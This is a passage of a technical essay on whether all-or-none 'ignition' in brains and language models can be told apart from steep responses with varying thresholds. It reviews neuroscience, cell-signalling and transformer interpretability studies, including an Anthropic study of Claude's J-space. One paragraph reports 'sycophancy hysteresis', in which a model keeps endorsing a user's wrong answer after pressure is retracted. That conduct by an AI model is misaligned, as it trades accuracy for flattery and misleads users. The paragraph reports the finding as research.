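The response lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only if the threshold is within about 2.2s (exactly s ln 9) of the input. With s = 0.02, this distance is 0.044, or 0.22 standard deviations, so only 17% of responses lie in the middle. Half of the rest are below 0.1 and half are above 0.9. With s = 0.2, the distance is 2.2 standard deviations, and 97% of responses lie in the middle.

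| Scale of the response, s | Responses between 0.1 and 0.9 | Peaks in the distribution | Standard deviation of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17% | two | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 73% | two | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 97% | one | 0.21 |

At the average threshold, the distribution has two peaks whenever the standard deviation of the threshold is more than √2 times s. The curve does not have to be very steep. At s = 0.1, the distribution has two narrow peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98, but most responses lie between them. Because two peaks can occur without an empty middle, researchers should report whether they find each.

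Variability can peak at the average threshold even when the outcomes form only one cluster. With s = 0.2, which produces one cluster, the standard deviation falls from 0.21 at the average threshold to 0.07 when the input is 0.6 higher or lower, because a varying threshold has the most effect where the response curve is steepest.

This alternative also fits the equations of the bifurcation model. If the response is practically a step and the threshold varies between trials according to a logistic distribution, the proportion of high responses is β(s). The unimodal model that Sergent and colleagues rejected does not let the threshold vary in this way. Their comparison is therefore strong evidence for two clusters of late activity, but it does not distinguish two stable states from a steep response with a varying threshold. Such a response could also explain bimodal responses in a language model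 such as Claude.

Thresholds in the brain vary. In the passive session, the peak in variability moved to vowels about 2 decibels stronger, which Sergent and colleagues attribute to inattention to the sounds. If attention also varies within a session, the threshold will vary too. *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* (2017) found that small differences in brain activity before a stimulus had little effect on the outcome, but large ones could redirect the response onto a path associated with unconscious processing. These paths were transient, so two kinds of response need not end in two stable states.

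### Evidence from cells

Biologists have found the same ambiguity in cells, where they can measure thousands of individual responses and alter the feedback in a model. In *Emergence of bimodal cell population responses*, Birtwistle, Rauch and colleagues (2012) exposed cultured human kidney cells to a growth factor and measured how much of the signalling protein ERK became active in each of 10,000 cells. After five minutes the cells formed two clear clusters, which biologists usually take as a sign of a switch inside each cell.

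They then simulated the signalling pathway with positive feedback, no feedback and negative feedback. Only the version with positive feedback showed hysteresis when they raised and lowered the input in small steps. But when they gave each simulated cell its own amounts of the signalling proteins and its own level of input, all three versions produced two clusters. In the version with negative feedback, each cell responded gradually apart from a threshold at low input, and that threshold varied from cell to cell.

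The clusters' positions were more informative than their number. In the experiment, the average activity of the responding cells rose with the dose at early times and fell as time passed. Only the version with negative feedback reproduced both changes, although Birtwistle and colleagues could not rule out the others for every choice of parameters. *In search of noise-induced bimodality* (Kim and Sauro, 2012) attributes the two clusters to noise alone. This slightly overstates the role of noise, which would not have produced two clusters without the threshold.

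Other experiments support the rule that clustering depends on both steepness and variation in threshold. *Dynamic hydrogen peroxide levels reveal a rate-dependent sensitivity in B-cell lymphoma signaling* (2024) estimated both quantities for three proteins and used them to predict which doses would produce two clusters, and the predictions matched the data. One protein had the most variable threshold but a shallow response, and formed two clusters only under particular conditions. Variation in threshold may also benefit cells. According to *Expression variation and covariation impair analog and enable binary signaling control* (2018), without it every cell would switch at the same input, and a tissue could not use signal strength to control how many cells respond.

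Slow random changes inside a cell can have the same effect as differences between cells. If a gene turns on and off at random, and the amount of its protein adjusts faster than the gene switches, most cells will contain either a lot of the protein or very little. In 2010, To and Maheshri demonstrated bimodal gene expression without bistability in yeast, using a gene that promoted its own activity.

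### One cluster from two stable states

Conversely, a bistable system may produce only one cluster because all its trials end in the same state. If every trial starts in the low state and the noise is too weak to push activity past the unstable state, all the responses will be low.

Strong noise can also hide the two states by switching the system too often. Suppose a system spends an average time T in each state before switching at random, and the experimenter averages its activity over a window of fixed length. If the window lasts 0.1T, about 90% of windows contain no switch and give measurements that are fully low or fully high. If it lasts 10T, each window contains about ten switches, and the measurements form a single cluster halfway between the two states, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 times the distance between them.

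Averaging over space has a similar effect. If 100 patches of cortex switch independently and each is on half the time, their average stays near one half, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If they switch together, the average is either 0 or 1. A single cluster in a signal from a large area is therefore reasonable evidence against that area switching as a unit, if the measurement is precise enough, but it is weak evidence against switches in small groups of neurons.

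Interactions can also merge two clusters. Shu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Bistability versus Bimodal Distributions in Gene Regulatory Processes from Population Balance*, simulated bacteria that exchange DNA in response to a chemical signal. When each cell responded only to its own inhibitor, random variation split the population into two clusters around the cells' two stable states. When 30,000 cells released the inhibitor into shared surroundings, they formed one cluster, even if they had started as two. In another simulation, the population formed two clusters even without bistability, because the cells carried different numbers of copies of the relevant genes. Shu and colleagues conclude that bistability is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for a bimodal population.

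### Following single trials

An experimenter can distinguish two stable states from a varying threshold by tracking trials with intermediate activity. In the one-variable model with w = 1.5 and an input of 0.25, activity at 0.40 falls and activity at 0.60 rises. The system's feedback drives activity away from the unstable state at 0.50, and the distance from it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2τ, so intermediate activity doesn't last. In a system with one stable state, a trial whose threshold gives a response of 0.40 stays at 0.40 as long as its input and threshold don't change.

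Sergent and colleagues fitted each 30-millisecond window separately, so their model comparison does not use this information. Their recordings are long enough for such an analysis, but measurement noise would seriously complicate it. An extreme reading is often partly error, so the next reading will tend to be less extreme, which could hide a movement away from the middle. The experimenter would also have to check that the input was steady, because in the brain the input to higher areas changes as the sensory response fades.

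Researchers can also estimate each trial's effective input from early sensory activity and activity before the stimulus. If a varying threshold fully explains the two clusters, trials that match on everything affecting the threshold should give similar late responses. If two clusters remain among matched trials, the case for two states is stronger, but unmeasured differences between the trials could still explain them.

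### Evidence for graded awareness

Other experiments on people have not found the empty middle. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (2021) lists studies in which people gave middle ratings to masked shapes, moving dots and faint striped patterns. Sergent and Dehaene themselves obtained middle ratings for masked words, and a follow-up by Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn found them for words in the attentional blink. The 2021 study also shows that a model with only continuous variables describes visibility ratings adequately, which makes a graded account viable. But people may also choose a middle rating because they are unsure what they saw.

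The method of reporting may matter too. *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (Overgaard, 2006), a reply to Sergent and Dehaene, compares methods of reporting during a visual task and contrasts the sharp transition they described with the view that perception varies continuously in clarity. A defender of ignition can answer that middle ratings describe weak but conscious contents. This fits the bifurcation model but makes the theory harder to test, because there should still be a gap between the weakest conscious experience and none, and a rating scale may be too coarse to reveal it.

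Instead of using visibility ratings, some researchers have asked people to reproduce what they saw. Asplund and colleagues showed people a rapid stream of coloured shapes and asked for the colours of two targets. They modelled the errors as a mixture of responses near the true colour and random guesses. When the second target came soon after the first, people guessed more often, but their other answers were no less precise. Asplund and colleagues concluded that people either become conscious of a target or do not. *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* (2016) reached a similar conclusion about striped patterns, using a cue that drew attention to a pattern's location after the pattern had disappeared.

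*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* (2020) raises a strong objection to this use of mixtures. In its model of neural coding, a weaker signal broadens the errors, but the width that the mixture assigns to non-guesses has an upper limit. Beyond that limit, further weakening appears as more guessing. In the colour experiment, the width was close to the limit even when the targets were far apart, so a gradual loss of signal could have produced the same evidence for all-or-none access.

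*Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* (2025) also points out that people may detect fewer targets either because their perception is worse or because they demand more evidence before saying yes. Some stages of processing may be graded and others all-or-none. *Discrete and continuous mechanisms of temporal selection in rapid visual streams* (2017) found in brain recordings that attention first strengthened several images in a rapid stream in a graded way. About 370 milliseconds after an image appeared, sustained activity occurred only for the images people reported.

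A compact disc stores music as ones and zeros, but listeners do not hear only two levels of sound. Windey (2014) asks researchers who call something graded to specify whether they mean the neural representation, the experience or the report, since one can be graded while another is not. Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019), in *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, explored this possibility by simulating an auditory area, a visual area and a third area that combined their signals and sent feedback to both. They counted a sound or flash as perceived if activity peaked above one threshold in the combining area and another in the relevant sensory area. They calculated reaction time as 300 milliseconds minus an amount proportional to the total activity in the combining area. When a sound and a flash came together, the average reaction time was 193 milliseconds if the network perceived both, 229 if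 it perceived one and 283 if it perceived neither.

Noel and colleagues found a similar order in 29 people, who each took part for about 10 hours. A faint sound, flash or both appeared near one hand, followed by a vibration on a finger, usually of the same hand. People responded to the vibration faster when it was on the same side as the cue. When the cue combined a sound and a flash, their reaction time on same-side trials was 0.86 times that on opposite-side trials if they had noticed both parts, 0.91 times if they had noticed one and 0.96 times if they had noticed neither. The researchers conclude that simple networks built on all-or-none principles can support graded experience.

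The result is compatible with ignition, since two contents that each enter consciousness completely or not at all give three levels of awareness (neither, one or both). It is less informative about how ignition itself could produce graded reports, because the simulated networks had no self-sustaining state. Together, an area's own excitation and the feedback it received could supply at most 7 units of input, but the sensory areas had thresholds of at least 8, so activity died away after the stimulus.

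The human averages could also come from a mix of two kinds of response. The value of 0.91 is exactly halfway between 0.86 and 0.96, so people who noticed one part of the cue might have responded on half the trials as if they had noticed both parts and on the other half as if they had noticed neither.

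## What can stand for time in an artificial network

Two stable states, hysteresis and lasting activity are all properties of systems whose state at one moment affects their state at the next. An artificial network carries out a series of calculations that give the same results whether they take a millisecond or an hour, so an experimenter looking for ignition in one first has to decide which steps count as time. A transformer, the type of network behind Claude and most other language models, offers three possibilities, and each allows different tests.

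### How a transformer processes text

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The model's layers then update it one after another. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each of these adds its result to the residual stream. If h is the vector before the update and F(h) is the result, the new vector is h + F(h), so any part of h that F(h) does not cancel passes on to the next layer.

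After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and starts another pass. Each pass is feedforward, so only the chosen token returns to the first layer.

In a transformer, time could mean depth, because the residual stream changes from layer to layer, or the sequence of tokens, which grows as the model writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude, describes these as the transformer's two time dimensions. In looped models, time could also mean the repetitions of a single block.

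| What counts as time | Two stable states | Hysteresis | Activity that outlasts its input | Two clusters of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in one pass | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible, though a copied vector can look like it | Possible |
| Repetitions of one block | Possible if the block and the input stay the same | Possible if the state carries over when the input changes | Possible if the experimenter can remove the input | Possible |
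| Tokens written and read back | Possible if earlier text counts as state and not as input | Possible on the same condition | Possible, but stored text can imitate it | Possible, but random choice of tokens can imitate it |

### One response for each input

Once training has fixed a model's weights, a single pass is a function of its input. Suppose an experimenter shows a model an image at rising and then falling contrast, with a separate pass for each contrast. Nothing carries over between passes, so the model's response at 40% contrast will be the same both times, apart from rounding errors. The model therefore cannot show hysteresis, and no input can have two stable states. If the whole series goes into one pass, the response to the last image may depend on the earlier ones, but they are then part of the input.

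Activity also cannot outlast its input in the sense that matters for ignition. A token's vector can persist from the first layer to the last without any feedback, simply because each layer adds little to it.

A forward pass can still have a steep response curve, and its responses can fall into two clusters. Identical inputs give identical vectors, so the clusters must come from some variation, such as different sentences that shift the threshold for the same ambiguous word.

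### Depth as an unrolled recurrent network

Something like ignition might still happen in a single forward pass. A recurrent network that runs for twenty steps can be "unrolled" into a feedforward network with twenty identical layers that does the same calculation. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes from this equivalence that no task requires a recurrent network. Gurnee and colleagues add that a transformer's layers need not be identical, so a transformer with as many layers as a recurrent network has steps can do everything that network can, and more.

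Some trained transformers come close to repeating the same computation across layers. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. They replaced the layers of one such network, DINOv2, with two blocks that each ran several times, and trained the blocks to reproduce the original vectors at every layer. The copy kept 96% of the original's accuracy at classifying images, and a copy with three blocks kept 98%. This is good evidence that neighbouring layers do similar work, but weaker evidence of learned dynamics, because the method reproduced untrained networks even better than trained ones. The three-block copy also improved when each block received a signal indicating which layer to reproduce, which means the rule it applied changed from step to step.

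Dehaene and Naccache concede that in Claude "autonomous recurrent activity is largely absent", and they count this as a key difference from the brain. They see two factors that mitigate it. Citing Jacobs and colleagues, they suggest that successive layers could mimic the workspace's changes over time. They also note that a model forms a loop when it reads back the text it writes.

Unrolling preserves everything that happens during a run of fixed length, including how fast differences grow and which way each state moves, but the unrolled network can't run for longer. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes a recurrent network that stops once its confidence is high enough, so it takes more steps on difficult images, while an ordinary feedforward network takes the same number for every image.

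This matters for ignition because a stable state would last if the system kept running. In the one-variable model at w = 1.65, activity is not self-sustaining, but it takes about 14τ to fall by half. If each layer stood for 0.2τ, twenty layers would cover only 4τ, and the slow decay would look much like a stable state.

A fixed point also requires the same rule to apply at every step. As Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) point out in *Chaos in reason*, a transformer's layers have different weights, so one layer may leave a state unchanged and the next may change it.

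Gurnee and colleagues suggest that conscious perception may depend on the number of successive processing steps, with recurrence being only the brain's way of obtaining them. That may be true of some of the workspace's functions, but it cannot be true of ignition as Dehaene defines it, because ignition requires sustained activity and a long series of steps can occur without it.

### Twenty gentle layers and one steep layer

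A pass can nevertheless have a close counterpart to two stable states. Let m describe where a vector lies between two concepts, such as cat and dog, with −1 for cat, +1 for dog and 0 for an equal mixture. Suppose that each layer changes m to

m′ = 1.2m − 0.2m³.

Near the boundary at m = 0, the cubic term is negligible, so each layer multiplies small differences by 1.2. Twenty layers multiply them by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. At m = 1 and m = −1, a layer leaves m unchanged, and small differences around these values shrink to 0.6 of their size at each layer. States on either side of the boundary therefore move towards the plateau on their side, at m = 1 or m = −1.

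With infinitely many layers, the plateaus would be stable states and the boundary an unstable one. The input sets only the starting value of m, so each input still has one final response. The final response goes from 10% to 90% of its range when the starting value changes by only 0.06, compared with 1.6 without any layers.

A second network can give nearly the same final response in a different way. Its first layer computes

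m′ = 2/(1 + e^(−76m)) − 1,

which is the S-shaped response of a single unit, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Its other nineteen layers copy the result.

| Starting m | Gentle layers, after 5 | After 10 | After 20 | One steep layer, then copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

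A network that sharpens its response gradually across layers and one that sharpens it all at once would be hard to tell apart from the last layer alone. Recordings from every layer would reveal this difference, but not whether the later layers actively keep the state on its plateau. A network that sharpened gradually for ten layers and then copied the result would look much the same in its later layers as one whose layers all pull the state towards the plateaus.

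### Pushing an activation and watching it return

An experimenter can settle this by changing the vector at a middle layer and letting the remaining layers run. In both example networks, a starting value of 0.5 leads to a value close to 1 after ten layers. If the experimenter then lowers that value by 0.2, the next ten layers shrink the gap between the changed and unchanged runs to 0.002 in the gentle network but leave it at 0.2 in the copying network.

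If the experimenter lowers m by 1.2, to about −0.2, the gentle network carries it to −0.85 by the last layer, so the push switches the answer from dog to cat. If m is exactly 0 at the middle layer, a push of 0.1 grows to 0.54. A network that shrank every difference would also correct the small push near the plateau, but it would not amplify a push at the boundary.

The test is harder in a real transformer, where the residual stream vector usually grows in length with depth. Suppose a push adds 1 unit at a right angle to a vector of length 10, turning it by about 6 degrees. If later layers add the same 90 units along the original direction to both the pushed and unpushed vectors, the angle between them falls below 1 degree, even though no layer has undone the push. A better measure divides the gap between the two vectors by the distance between the two concepts at the same layer.

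Attention could also restore a pushed vector by copying the original content from other positions in the text. The experimenter can check for this by holding the output of attention constant.

In *Activation Plateaus*, a study of the language model GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in their last token and gradually moved the vector at that token from one text's value to the other's. For some pairs, the output changed little at first, then switched quickly and changed little again. They measured the change as the distance to one endpoint divided by the sum of the distances to both, which avoids the problem of growing vectors.

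The switch became sharper at each successive layer. Inserting the intermediate vectors late in the network also produced a switch, which was sharper the more layers lay between the insertion and the measurement. If a single steep layer had caused the switch, vectors inserted after it would have changed evenly. This is strong evidence, at least for those pairs, that many gentle layers produce the switch together. Other pairs gave nearly straight curves. Holding attention constant made little difference, whereas holding the MLPs' output constant removed the plateaus. Gurnee and colleagues also saw mixtures of two concepts sharpen across Claude's layers.

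Training seems to create these plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found none in untrained models, and the boundaries between them became sharper with more training and in larger models. A path between two texts usually crossed one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off along it. The sharp change is therefore a property of the whole network more than of any one unit.

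In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated a vector at an early layer of six language models towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the effect near the last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect, but beyond this plateau the effect grew rapidly. The plateau ended at smaller rotations for directions with a recognisable meaning, such as wealth or gender, than for mixtures of two such directions. With their typical fitted value, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions needs a rotation about 5% larger. Random directions showed no such difference. The small initial response could mean that later layers correct errors, but they acknowledge that the layers might instead return unusual vectors to the range the model normally uses. Returning vectors to that range would not by itself create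 two plateaus, so a test for two plateaus needs to push the vector along the line between two concepts.

The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Jacobs and colleagues found that vectors in a vision transformer moved back towards their original path after small pushes. But they compared only the vectors' directions, so some of this return may reflect growing length. The token that collects information for classifying the image became more sensitive to pushes in late layers. In *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), vectors in a language model returned to their usual path only from some layers and some starting points. Vectors moved at the first layer or close to the last often ended far from that path. A change at the first layer amounts to a different input, and a change near the end leaves few layers to correct it, so these failures do not rule out correction in between.

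Jaca and colleagues pushed vectors at the bottom of a small language model. The effect grew quickly in the early layers, levelled off, and then shrank in the last few. It was almost exactly proportional to the size of the push. Any smooth system responds this way to small enough pushes, whether or not it has plateaus, so only larger pushes could reveal a boundary.

### Repeating the same block

A looped model removes the main obstacle to talking about stable states, because it can apply the same rule at every step. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) describes a network that passes an image through one block many times. More repetitions add computation but no weights, and any change in what the block does must come from the changing state.

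Not every looped model qualifies. In *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026), the block's weights vary smoothly with the repetition number. A state that stops changing has not necessarily reached a fixed point, because the different weights at the next repetition may change it again.

The tests an experimenter can run also depend on how the network receives its input. If the image only sets the starting state, the experimenter can look for two stable states by starting the network from different images, but cannot raise and lower the input during a run. If the network receives the image again at each repetition, the experimenter can change it gradually, hold it constant or remove it. All four marks of ignition then have their ordinary meaning, and the remaining difficulty is calculating the stable states.

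### Text that a model writes and reads back

A model that generates text also has a loop, but the loop carries very little information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits back to the bottom layer, far less than the thousands of numbers in the residual stream can hold. Attention can also retrieve vectors that the model computed at earlier positions, so, as Gurnee and colleagues note, the workspace doesn't have to keep its contents active. A concept can reappear a thousand tokens later because attention has retrieved it, much as a person can look something up in a notebook.

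*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports an effect called "sycophancy hysteresis". A user repeatedly insists on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure. In Mistral-7B, the probability of the wrong answer on one set of questions was still 0.66 higher after this request than in a conversation without pressure. A retraction or a stronger instruction restored normal answers in only two or three of 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the earlier conversation restored them in all 14.

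This counts as hysteresis if the input is only the latest question, because the model's answer then depends on its history, but not if the input is the whole text, because the two conversations are then different inputs. The deletion experiment shows that the text carries the effect under either definition. Recovery improved as Shnaidman removed more of the user's insistent messages, and was complete only when all of them were gone. A latch would more likely release abruptly partway through the deletions, although averages over many questions could hide such jumps.

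Other studies describe the loop in terms of two states. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) records whether a behaviour is present or absent in each turn of a conversation, and estimates how likely it is to stay that way in the next turn. If the model has a 90% chance of staying in either state, the influence of the first turn is multiplied by 0.8 with each further turn, so it halves in about three turns. This is a useful measure of persistence, but it cannot show that there are two states, because the method sorts every turn into one of two categories.

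*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes that correct and false answers are two basins, regions from which text generation is drawn to different outcomes. A change at a single step turned a correct answer into a false one in 87.5% of cases. This result fits the proposal, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model rereads a false token at every later step and tends to stay consistent with it.

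Choosing tokens can also produce two clusters without any sharp change inside the model. If a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, its answers on repeated runs will form two separate groups, even if its internal state lies exactly halfway between them. Even when the model always picks the most probable token, a tiny change can have a large delayed effect. Jaca and colleagues found that slightly different runs usually produced identical text for a while, then diverged quickly once their tokens differed. Such runs need not settle into two stable states.

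An experimenter could test for self-sustaining activity in the loop by limiting how far back the model can read. Suppose the model keeps only the 50 most recent tokens, and the experimenter removes the original prompt once the model has begun to write. If a topic lasts for 500 tokens, the model must have rewritten it about ten times, so stored text alone cannot explain why the topic lasted. The experimenter could then replace a few tokens and see whether the topic returns.

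## Sharp switching between two concepts inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers looked for something like ignition within single passes of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they gave the model blends of two country names. As the blend changed, the middle layers switched abruptly from one country to the other, and the responses to the most ambiguous blends formed two clusters. Both results resemble recordings from brains, but a steep response whose threshold varies between sentences would also produce them.

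### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The researchers began by looking for the concepts that Claude is ready to put into words. A small change to the residual stream at a middle layer alters the final layer's vector at the same position and at later ones. For very small changes the effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. In any one text, this matrix partly reflects what the model happens to be doing there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

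J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies a vector by J_ℓ and then converts the result into a score for every token, as the model does with its final vector. The scores rank the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In one test, Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and then copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. The top word in a range of layers was "orange".

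At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called its J-lens vector. Only a few of these are strongly active at once. The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, but it strongly affects what the model reports. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the J-space part of one concept for that of another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining part, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%.

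The study samples 25 evenly spaced layers and numbers them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. At about that depth, the lens's readings become sharply peaked on a few words, and the top word begins to persist from one position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues treat layers 38 to 92 as the workspace. These statistics all come from the lens, which may fail to read earlier layers, so the researchers wanted evidence for the starting point that did not depend on the lens.

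### Blending two countries

A token's embedding is its vector before the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture,

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A,

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of two countries and α is the proportion of country A. The mixture filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They combined sixteen pairs of countries with forty sentences, varied α from 0 to 1, and recorded the activation at the position of the blended word.

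At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the straight line from pure B to pure A. If h(α) is the activation for a given blend, this projection share amounts to

s(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|².

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, so vectors that grow with depth do not distort it. Its formula also contains no S-shaped function that could create a threshold by itself.

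In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply around a threshold. The transition width, which would be 0.8 for an exactly proportional response, fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors had a somewhat narrower transition than the part outside the J-space, and reached its minimum width in an earlier layer.

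The sharpening therefore began well before the proposed start of the workspace and was nearly complete soon after it. It was spread over a fifth of the model's depth, which suggests that many layers each contributed a little, rather than one layer producing most of it.

The lens readings changed over the same layers. At first, neither country ranked highly in the vocabulary. A few layers later, the correct country ranked near the top for a pure input, but neither country did for an ambiguous blend. By layer 38, one of the two countries ranked highly even for the most ambiguous blends.

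For each pair, Gurnee and colleagues then found the value of α that was most ambiguous on average and plotted the shares from every trial at that value. In early layers, the shares were mostly near 0.5. About halfway through the model, most shares in the J-space were close to 0 or 1, while many outside it were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace layers, the shares formed two clusters both inside and outside the J-space, and the J-space clusters were more distinct.

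### Different sentences, different thresholds

Gurnee and colleagues note that an average near 0.5 could mean either that every response is ambiguous or that the responses "stochastically prefer one concept or the other". Their plots rule out the first explanation for the later layers. But a single pass contains no randomness, so the clusters come from differences between sentences.

A sentence can favour one country before the blended word appears. "My sister has always wanted to visit" probably suits a popular holiday destination better than a country with few tourists, so the blend may need less of the popular country's embedding to tip the response toward that country. At a blend that is balanced on average, only some sentences will then be past their thresholds, which is enough to split steep responses into two clusters.

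The study's analysis indicates that thresholds differ between sentences. To plot how the switch develops across layers, Gurnee and colleagues measured α relative to each trial's threshold, which lines up sentences that switch at different values of α. For the clusters, they used a single α for each pair of countries, so any differences between sentences remained.

When thresholds differ, a narrower transition leaves fewer intermediate shares, which can also explain why the J-space clusters are more distinct. If the thresholds for a pair had a standard deviation of 0.1, a transition width of 0.2 would leave 68% of the shares between 0.1 and 0.9, but a width of 0.05 would leave only 20%. The clusters therefore largely result from the steepness that Gurnee and colleagues had already measured, and they add little independent evidence for ignition.

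Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, measured how often this problem misleads a formal test. Van Rooyen simulated datasets to match the design of a language-model experiment, then applied the statistical models that Sergent and colleagues had fitted to brain recordings. Each simulated item had a graded response, but thresholds differed between items. With the widest spread of thresholds, the test wrongly found two states in 651 of 1,000 datasets. Across twelve graded settings, it did so in 989 of 12,000.

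Van Rooyen's version of the test for language models made no such errors, and it detected two states in 599 of the 600 datasets that had them, though all 600 were easy cases. Its uncertainty intervals were too narrow in half of the graded settings, so it is not yet ready for a decisive experiment. Gurnee and colleagues used neither test, but their clusters have the same weakness as the simulated data because the sentences differ between trials.

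An experimenter could test this explanation using the probability Claude assigns to each country as the next token just before the blended word. If sentences that make country A more probable also switch to A at a lower α, context explains at least part of the clustering. The experimenter could also set α to each sentence's threshold. If the network contains only continuous operations, every sentence has some blend that gives a share of exactly 0.5, however narrow the transition is.

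### Choosing a content and letting one in

Most experiments on ignition include stimuli too weak for people to notice. Here the overall strength of the stimulus hardly changes, because every reduction in one country comes with an equal increase in the other. A sharp choice between two contents therefore does not show a sharp boundary between entering the workspace and staying out, and the same is true of the grids of dots in the hysteresis experiment.

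The projection share cannot measure entry. If the two countries' directions are equally long and at right angles, an activation has a share of 0.5 whether it contains neither country, half of each, or both at full strength. A share of 0.5 in the early layers might therefore mean that both countries are present or that neither is.

The J-lens ranks are more informative here because they show that pure inputs become readable at earlier layers than ambiguous ones. However, a word's rank depends on the scores of all the other words. When thousands of words have similar scores, a small increase can move a country's name past most of them, so a jump in rank may reflect only a gradual change in activity.

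Fading a single country would be a better test of entry. An experimenter could blend its embedding with the average embedding of many countries, so that the sentence still mentions a country but which one becomes less and less clear. As the country's share of the blend increases, activity along its J-lens vector should stay low up to some proportion and then jump if entry is all-or-none, or rise smoothly if entry is graded.

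Gurnee and colleagues report no test of hysteresis or persistence in this experiment, and separate passes could not show hysteresis anyway. The switch stays sharp in later layers, but without a push-and-return test, those layers may only be copying the result. The recordings come only from the blended word's position, so they do not show whether the winning country affected the rest of the text.

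Another concern is that blended embeddings never occur in ordinary text. Later layers may move such an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar one, which could produce the same sharp switch even if the model has no general tendency to resolve ambiguous evidence. Testing the model on sentences with natural clues to two countries would avoid this problem.

### The case for ignition

The experiment still supports more than a steep response to a single stimulus. Claude's J-space typically has about 25 active vectors at a time, so it had room for both countries, and the early layers preserved the blend. The later layers strengthened whichever country was ahead and weakened the other. This kind of competition is part of ignition in workspace theory, and it is absent from the example of a dimmer with one knob.

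The depth at which the switch becomes sharp also supports the workspace interpretation. The main measurement does not use the J-lens, yet the response became sharp at about the layer where the lens begins to give meaningful readings. The apparent start of the workspace is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the lens. The evidence is weaker because the response began to sharpen much earlier, and because sampling only 25 layers can make boundaries look more abrupt than they are.

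The objection about differing sentences also applies, in part, to brains. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, spontaneous activity before the stimulus determined whether an identical stimulus caused ignition. Earlier words could have a similar effect in a language model, so the difference between sentences is not a good reason to dismiss the result. But the simulated brain also had feedback that sustained its activity, and its response counts as ignition in the strong sense because of that feedback, not because of the clusters.

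Gurnee and colleagues mention one more possible sign of ignition. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of simpler features, and found that J-space features were active less often than average but more strongly when active. They describe this as consistent with all-or-nothing dynamics, but it is weak evidence, because any feature for a specific concept, such as France, will be inactive in most texts and may be strong in the few about it.

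They observe some competition for access to the J-space but write that "it is unclear whether this mirrors the sharp, competitive 'ignition'" found in the brain. They also say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. This caution is justified because the experiment provides good evidence of winner-take-all amplification within a pass, but no evidence of activity that sustains itself.

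### Similar switching in smaller models

Sharp switching also occurs in models that nobody has shown to have a workspace. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, published two years earlier, describes a similar experiment on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues took two texts, recorded each text's vector at the last position after the first layer, and replaced that vector with blends of the two. They then measured how far each blend moved the vector after the last layer.

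For "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, jumped, and then hardly changed again. For two texts about opening a dusty book, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly. Janiak and colleagues based their finding that larger models have sharper boundaries on a bigger test, which used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books.

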